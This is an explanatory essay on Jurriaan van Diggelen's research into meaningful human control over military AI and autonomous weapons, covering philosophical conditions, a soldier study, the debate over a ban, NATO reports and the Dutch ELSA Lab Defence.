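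The best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control avoids the problem in another way. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two necessary conditions. The first is *tracking*: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it, both in the situation that arises and in others that could have arisen. They illustrate this with image software that told wolves from huskies without error, but only by relying on the snow in the background, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow. Similarly, a drone that would not take a funeral into account fails the tracking condition even if it never encounters one, and testers can find this out before take-off.

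The other condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must both understand what it can do and realise that others may hold them responsible for its effects. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but think only the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody is in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders meet this condition at present. Before using an autonomous weapon, a commander would have to judge, among other things, its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the chance of switching it off in time and its resistance to hacking.

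Both accounts allow prior control, since neither requires control to be close to the event in time or space. They differ on whose control counts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the reasons of designers, legislators and policymakers, while van Diggelen dismisses the slaughterbot's manufacturer as too remote. He is less strict in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, written with Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and others, which adopts tracking and tracing as requirements and spreads the work of meeting them over governance, design, development and operation.

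Tracking does not specify which reasons matter. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates immediate intentions from wider aims and notes that a system can follow the intentions perfectly while failing the aims. The drone over the village, for example, avoids every sacred building on its list but still offends the mourners, whom the list was presumably also meant to respect.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, finds that the field still lacks a general method for putting such conditions into practice. The five patterns help because they name abilities that armed forces could train and test. But there is still no established test for anticipatory awareness or system understanding, and the authors say researchers know far less about both than about situation awareness.

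### What eight soldiers thought of a robot dog

The 2023 chapter includes a small study of how soldiers experience control. Van Diggelen and colleagues invited eight soldiers to a laboratory to walk on a treadmill through a virtual town in the fictional country of Maresland. After an explosion in a block of flats, one team had to rescue victims and another to gather intelligence covertly on possible attackers. Each team had three soldiers and five dog-shaped robots with cameras, heat sensors and microphones. The robots had abilities that the researchers expected real robots to have in about eight years. They carried no weapons, because the Dutch Ministry of Defence did not envisage arming them.

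Several soldiers considered meaningful human control important but did not want to do extra work for it, such as approving many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. Some found it hard to tell whether a robot in front of them was their own or the enemy's.

The researchers responded to the complaint about workload by suggesting more prior control. That would reduce the number of approvals, but pure prior control, in which the robot doesn't report back, would make the other complaint worse. The soldiers seem to have wanted to know what the robot was doing without having to authorise it. The researchers also added a requirement for awareness of each robot's location and activities, which would meet that wish if the display doesn't add to their workload.

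A week later, the soldiers returned for a workshop on the values at stake in the mission. They wanted the robots to assist and people to remain responsible, and they thought human judgement was essential for deciding which victims needed help first. They expected trust to grow slowly and be lost quickly. They also pointed out that a robot that sees the world from a height of 70 centimetres may miss a victim whom a standing person would notice, and that an enemy who spots the robot knows soldiers are coming.

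A study like this is useful for finding requirements that designers have overlooked. It cannot show how common these opinions are among soldiers, or which pattern gives more control, since the researchers did not compare patterns. It also dealt mainly with whether people felt in control. The chapter lists two further things to measure: whether people had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether they afterwards found the team's decisions ethically appropriate.

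### Is teaming feasible yet?

When they presented the five patterns at the 2024 conference, van Diggelen and colleagues judged that control through human-machine teaming was "not yet feasible", because even the most sophisticated AI showed only elementary team behaviour. This still seems right for military use, although their reason is now dated. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes people who already work with AI agents on long projects, including a scientific team that shares specifications and files with its agents.

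According to Lindley and colleagues, these agents lack the habit of checking that everyone still understands the work in the same way. People check constantly by asking questions and making corrections, whereas language models tend to act as if the understanding is already shared. An agent may therefore keep following a plan in the shared files after circumstances have changed its meaning. In a military team, that plan could be an order. Lindley and colleagues base their framework on a few qualitative cases, and nobody has tested it yet.

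Good teammates also anticipate each other. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) had language models control a robot and a simulated human who did household tasks together without exchanging messages. Seeing what the partner was doing reduced wasted effort for all four models. Having to predict the partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. No real person took part, and the models were small or no longer new, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

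Establishing that trust is justified may be harder. In a computer simulation by Kalluri (2026), *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, trust was highest in the scenario with an unreliable robot, where the team succeeded at only 33.4% of its tasks. This shows that trust can be high in a model even when performance is poor, but it is weak evidence about real soldiers. Hunt (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tested 38 people in a firefighting game where a robot teammate declined to help immediately. Trust fell about equally whether or not the robot explained why, but it recovered better over time with an explanation. Such explanations are useful for keeping a team together, but they don't prove that the robot deserved to be trusted.

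Some researchers now doubt that a machine has to be a full teammate. Hepworth and colleagues hold that mutual trust does not apply to machines and that a commander can only develop confidence in them. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) likewise makes people responsible for forming an accurate mental model of an AI that does not share their intentions. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes that armed forces learn from how people handle animals. A dog handler cannot inspect the dog's reasoning, but knows from long experience with that dog what it will do and when to hold it back. This approach requires less of the machine than van Diggelen's fifth pattern and more of the soldier's training. It would work only for machines whose behaviour stays the same long enough for the soldier to learn it.

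## What does he advise governments and armed forces to do about autonomous weapons?

In the 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues advise armed forces to restrict the situations in which a machine may act by itself, rather than ban autonomous weapons in general. They advise banning a system outright only if it has no acceptable use. Armed land robots, for instance, might operate on open battlefields but not in towns, where they are more likely to meet civilians.

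Their example from current practice is the Goalkeeper, a gun system from the defence company Thales that protects ships against missiles and can fire autonomously. Navies use its autonomous mode only in open water and against fast incoming missiles. Targets are easy to identify there, and falling debris does less harm. The same gun in the same mode would be far more dangerous in a busy harbour.

The authors call such limits a "moral operational design domain", meaning the set of conditions in which a system, given its design, will behave in a morally acceptable way. Designers and users have to keep the system within those conditions. Van Diggelen and colleagues would ban systems for which no such conditions exist, by which they mean machines that can do great harm and are too unpredictable for people to control. The "slaughterbot", which van Diggelen later rejected with other co-authors,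 presumably belongs in this group.

The approach suits the sea better than the land. On land, refugees may cross a battlefield that was empty an hour earlier. The chapter also mentions enemies who hide fighters and weapons in hospitals and houses of worship. A rule that keeps robots out of towns would give such enemies another reason to go there. Someone has to notice when the conditions no longer hold and be able to stop the machine, which may be impossible if the radio link is down. The chapter doesn't say who should set the limits, or how much risk to civilians is acceptable within them.

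### The case for a ban

In his 2019 NATO talk, van Diggelen presented arguments on both sides. Supporters of autonomous weapons say that battles are becoming too fast for people and that artificial ethics could make war more humane. Opponents say that people should control individual attacks, not just whole operations, and that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee this.

Human Rights Watch, a leading member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, argued in its 2016 paper on meaningful human control that human control over the use of force protects human dignity, helps armed forces obey the law and keeps someone accountable. It said that a machine feels no compassion and cannot judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. It added that nobody can punish a machine, and that a commander who could not have foreseen an unlawful killing may escape blame. The campaign wants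 a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest.

In his summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, van Diggelen's main reply is that inspectors cannot find meaningful human control by examining a weapon, because control depends on people and context as well as technology. He compares such a ban with the one on chemical weapons, where inspectors can detect an illegal substance. The chapter adds that a total ban would give up the benefits of these machines. It raises the question of whether it is moral to send soldiers into the line of fire because a robot could not meet the requirement in every possible situation. The chapter also argues that a badly defined ban could irresponsibly weaken the states that accept it.

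He is right that an inspector could learn little from the weapon alone, because a software update may be enough to turn a remotely operated drone into an autonomous one. But the comparison with chemical weapons is weaker than it looks, because the Chemical Weapons Convention also takes account of purpose. A state may keep chlorine to treat water but not to fill shells. Campaigners can answer that a treaty could likewise prohibit a way of using machines, even if inspectors need other evidence to prove a violation. Van Diggelen's own proposal has the same difficulty, since an observer who sees an armed robot in a town cannot tell whether someone is steering it.

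Campaigners also answer the argument about soldiers' safety by pointing out that a ban on autonomous attacks would still allow remotely operated robots, which keep soldiers out of the line of fire too. Van Diggelen could reply that an enemy can jam the radio link. They disagree most in that situation, because campaigners would give up the attack, while he would allow it if the setting were suitable and someone had given adequate instructions beforehand.

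On other points, the two sides are closer than the word "ban" suggests. The chapter cites a 2015 letter in which more than 3,000 AI experts called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. That ban would not cover the Goalkeeper, a defensive system. Van Diggelen and colleagues would also ban uncontrollable systems, but they do not say whether the limits on other systems belong in a treaty or in each country's military rules. This matters a great deal to campaigners because a ministry can change its own rules at any time.

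States still have no treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the United Nations Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on them to negotiate one, as van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince note in *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* (2025). The expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had until the convention's 2026 review conference to agree on elements of an instrument. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result. Even if it agreed on the elements, states would still have to negotiate the treaty itself.

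### Software that advises commanders

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover software that only recommends a target or a plan. Van Diggelen discussed such decision-support systems on a panel at the first REAIM summit, a conference on responsible military AI that the Dutch government hosted in The Hague in February 2023. Woodcock (2023) summarises the panel in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*.

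Van Diggelen advised letting software calculate things such as troop safety or the chance of success, and leaving the commander to decide how much of one to risk for the other. The rule is useful, but the calculation already contains value judgements. For example, somebody has to decide whether "safety" includes the safety of civilians, and a developer may have done so long before the commander sees the result.

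He also thought users could more easily stay critical and catch mistakes if software set out the advantages and disadvantages of several actions, rather than just giving the one with the highest probability. The explanations would have to be short enough to read in the time available. He advised armed forces to keep watching how people use a system after delivery, since they often find uses its designers never intended. Armed forces should also find ways to measure problems such as poor explainability, because otherwise they cannot test whether a new version is better.

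When asked how anyone could test such complex systems, van Diggelen described a paradox. Testers should cover as many situations as possible, but they cannot know which new situations will arise. Engineers therefore cannot get the high confidence from testing AI that they expect from ordinary testing, and at some point users have to trust the system. That is uncomfortable if the system helps choose targets. It also strengthens his case for restricting the context, since a system that operates only in open water needs testing in far fewer situations.

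Two other panellists went further than he did. Neil Davison of the ICRC said that an algorithm's output is only a technical stand-in for a legal judgement. Software may recognise that someone is carrying a weapon, but whether a soldier may lawfully attack that person at that moment depends on much more than that. Davison said that the ICRC wants new international rules and that states should prohibit unpredictable weapons controlled by AI. The proposed ban is close to van Diggelen's view of systems with an empty domain.

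Klaudia Klonowska of the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, objected to the idea of meaningful human control itself. In her view, it assumes a person who judges independently of the machine, although in practice nobody can separate the person's influence on a decision from the machine's. If a commander picks one of three plans that software has drawn up, it is hard to say how much of the decision was the commander's. Van Diggelen could accept part of this objection, but his definition still leaves every moral decision to people.

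Van Diggelen took up a comparison with aviation that Gregor Pavlin of Thales had made. Flying became safer through pilot training, better aircraft, certified materials and much else, and the work never stopped. Van Diggelen expects the same of military AI, and said that governments cannot regulate it once and consider the matter solved. The 2023 chapter similarly suggests that meaningful human control may grow into a discipline like safety research, with its own training programmes, officers and standards.

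Pavlin used the comparison with aviation to argue for a standard way of analysing problems instead of new regulations. But aviation is very strictly regulated, and an airliner may not carry passengers without a certificate, so the comparison supports binding rules at least as well as it supports gradual improvement. Aviation also learns from published accident reports, whereas armed forces keep many of their failures secret.

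### Do experts mean the same thing by control?

Any rule about meaningful human control depends on people understanding the term in roughly the same way. For their 2025 study, van Diggelen and colleagues examined whether they do in two-hour interviews with 12 experts from Australia and the Netherlands. Four worked in human factors, four in engineering and AI, three in philosophy and one in the military.

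The researchers used the repertory grid, an interview technique that George Kelly introduced in 1955 to study how individuals see the world. The interviewer presents three things and asks which two are alike and how they differ from the third. Given a cat, a dog and an elephant, someone might say that cats and dogs are suitable as pets and elephants are not. The person continues with other sets of three until they can think of no new distinctions, then rates every item on each distinction from 1 to 5. The method produces numbers, as a questionnaire does, but the experts come up with the distinctions themselves.

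In this study, the experts compared eight systems:

- an ordinary car
- the remotely piloted Reaper
- a drone that hunts radars, like the Harpy
- the slaughterbot
- a robot that takes orders through a language model
- a robot teammate, illustrated with a clip from a *Terminator* film
- a computer virus inspired by Stuxnet, which looks for one particular kind of machine and attacks it
- a "cogwar agent", which spreads false stories on social media and learns to become more persuasive

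The experts came up with 156 distinctions. Many had different names but much the same meaning, and the researchers grouped 111 of them by hand into 17 shared ones. The most frequent concerned how autonomous a system is, how destructive it is, when people control it and whether it has a physical body. No distinction came up in all 12 interviews.

The researchers measured the overlap between each pair of experts by dividing the number of distinctions both had used by the number that at least one of them had used. Scores could range from 0, for lists with nothing in common, to 1, for identical lists. The average for all pairs in the study was about 0.18. Two experts with ten distinctions each would get that score if they shared three of them (3 out of 17).

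Van Diggelen and colleagues could not say whether this seemingly low number was unusual, because they knew of no other repertory grid study that had used the measure. An expert may also leave out a distinction without thinking it unimportant. The researchers attribute the result to the lack of a common language between disciplines, but they do not report whether two engineers overlapped more than an engineer and a philosopher did.

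The ratings are better evidence of real disagreement. Experts who used the same distinction gave fairly similar answers about when people control each system, with an average standard deviation of 0.7 points. They differed more on whether a system is part of a team (2.1 points, which is very large on a five-point scale) and on trust and moral sensitivity (1.4 points each). All three ideas are central to van Diggelen's account. However, team membership came up only three times and moral sensitivity only four, so those two figures rest on very few ratings.

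The researchers also asked everyone to rate how morally wrong each system was. The cogwar agent got the worst average rating, closely followed by the slaughterbot, although opinions varied widely. Most experts objected that the cogwar agent targets large numbers of citizens, has unpredictable effects and interferes with people's thinking. The cogwar agent is not a weapon in the usual sense, so the result supports van Diggelen's decision to apply meaningful human control to more than weapons.

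Some experts saw no fundamental difference between the slaughterbot and the drone that hunts radars, and a statistical analysis of all the ratings also placed the two close together. The line that van Diggelen and his co-authors draw between them is evidently not obvious even to specialists. Several experts said they could not judge a system without knowing more about how it had been tested and where it would be used, which fits his view that context matters.

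Twelve experts are too few to represent their fields, and the researchers warn that the ones they chose may hold unusual views. The group included one military expert and no lawyers, although the United Nations talks centre on the law of war. The descriptions were not neutral. The experts heard that the cogwar agent spreads fake news and conspiracy theories, and they knew the slaughterbot from a film made to alarm people.

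The researchers turned the shared distinctions into a map of choices and their consequences for designers. If a mission has to be covert, for example, the robot must send few radio signals. It then needs more autonomy, and the operator will know less about what it is doing. Before buying a system, a ministry could use the map to see how a requirement such as secrecy would reduce human control.

### His work for NATO

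Van Diggelen has also worked on these questions with other NATO countries. An exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, brought TNO together with organisations including NASA and the British defence laboratory Dstl. In his 2019 talk, van Diggelen presented the team's definition of meaningful human control, under which people must be able to "make informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems", so that they can bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one.

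Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, list the team's six dimensions of control. A person needs freedom of choice, the ability to change what the system does, and enough time. The person must also understand the situation, understand the system and be able to predict its behaviour. Each dimension is a matter of degree. Boardman and McNeish credit the definition to a later research group, HFM-330, but van Diggelen's slides already had the same wording in June 2019.

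This definition is looser than the one in the 2023 chapter. It does not mention moral decisions, and a machine could make one without breaching it, as long as people had been able to influence the machine in time. It is probably easier for many countries to accept, but it also rules out less.

UNIDIR's *Human-AI teaming webinar* (2023) introduces van Diggelen as chair of several NATO groups on meaningful human control but doesn't name the groups. He certainly took part in HFM-330, because the 2025 interview study mentions his experience there as one source for its eight systems.

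The group's final report, NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025. NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The report's introduction classifies control by when people exercise it, who exercises it and whether it is direct or indirect. These distinctions closely resemble the three questions behind van Diggelen's five patterns.

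The group identified 17 methods, ranging from design guidelines and measures of situation awareness to training for whole organisations. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* says that the group found no universal solution and recommends involving stakeholders from the early stages of development. The report uses a "holistic bowtie model" to show how the methods affect one another, from the individual user up to society. Van Diggelen co-wrote the 2024 handbook chapter on this model with Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues.

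Boardman and McNeish, who draw on the group's work, describe more concretely what a defence ministry would have to do. It would write human control into the requirements when buying a system, test for it before accepting delivery and train everyone involved. Commanders would set limits on where, when and how the system operates. The ministry would reassess the system whenever connecting it to others, and encourage people to report mistakes and losses of control.

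Boardman and McNeish also warn against "nominal" control, where a person is in the loop mainly to satisfy a policy. A ministry could follow most of the 17 methods and still have only nominal control, so governments also need to decide the minimum level of control they will accept.

### The ELSA Lab Defence

Van Diggelen leads the ELSA Lab Defence, a Dutch research consortium on the ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI. NL AIC's *The Defence ELSA Lab* lists TNO, the Asser Institute, The Hague University of Applied Sciences, the Netherlands Defence Academy, Leiden University and TU Delft as participants. Its members from Delft include Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who proposed the conditions of tracking and tracing.

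The Dutch Research Council funds the lab, which runs from 2022 to 2027, according to Leiden University. Five ministries, including Defence, support the wider research programme, according to the Asser Institute's *Research funding for ELSA Lab Defence project on military artificial intelligence*.

The lab follows developments in military AI, studies what the public and defence staff think of it, and is developing a method for analysing, designing and evaluating particular systems. Mondai's *ELSA-lab DEFENCE* mentions case studies on partly autonomous robots and on AI that counters cognitive warfare, the kind of manipulation that experts in the interview study condemned most strongly. The lab's grant paid for part of the interview study, so the study is one of the lab's results.

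4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, describes a first draft of the method. It begins by identifying the values at stake, such as safety, security and freedom, through interviews, workshops, observation and existing frameworks such as the European AI Act. The outcome depends heavily on who takes part. Security Delta's *ELSA Lab Defence for Responsible AI Usage Officially Launched* says that the ELSA labs involve the general public as well as companies, government and researchers. But the civilians most at risk from a military robot may live in the country where soldiers use it, and they are much harder to include in workshops held in the Netherlands.
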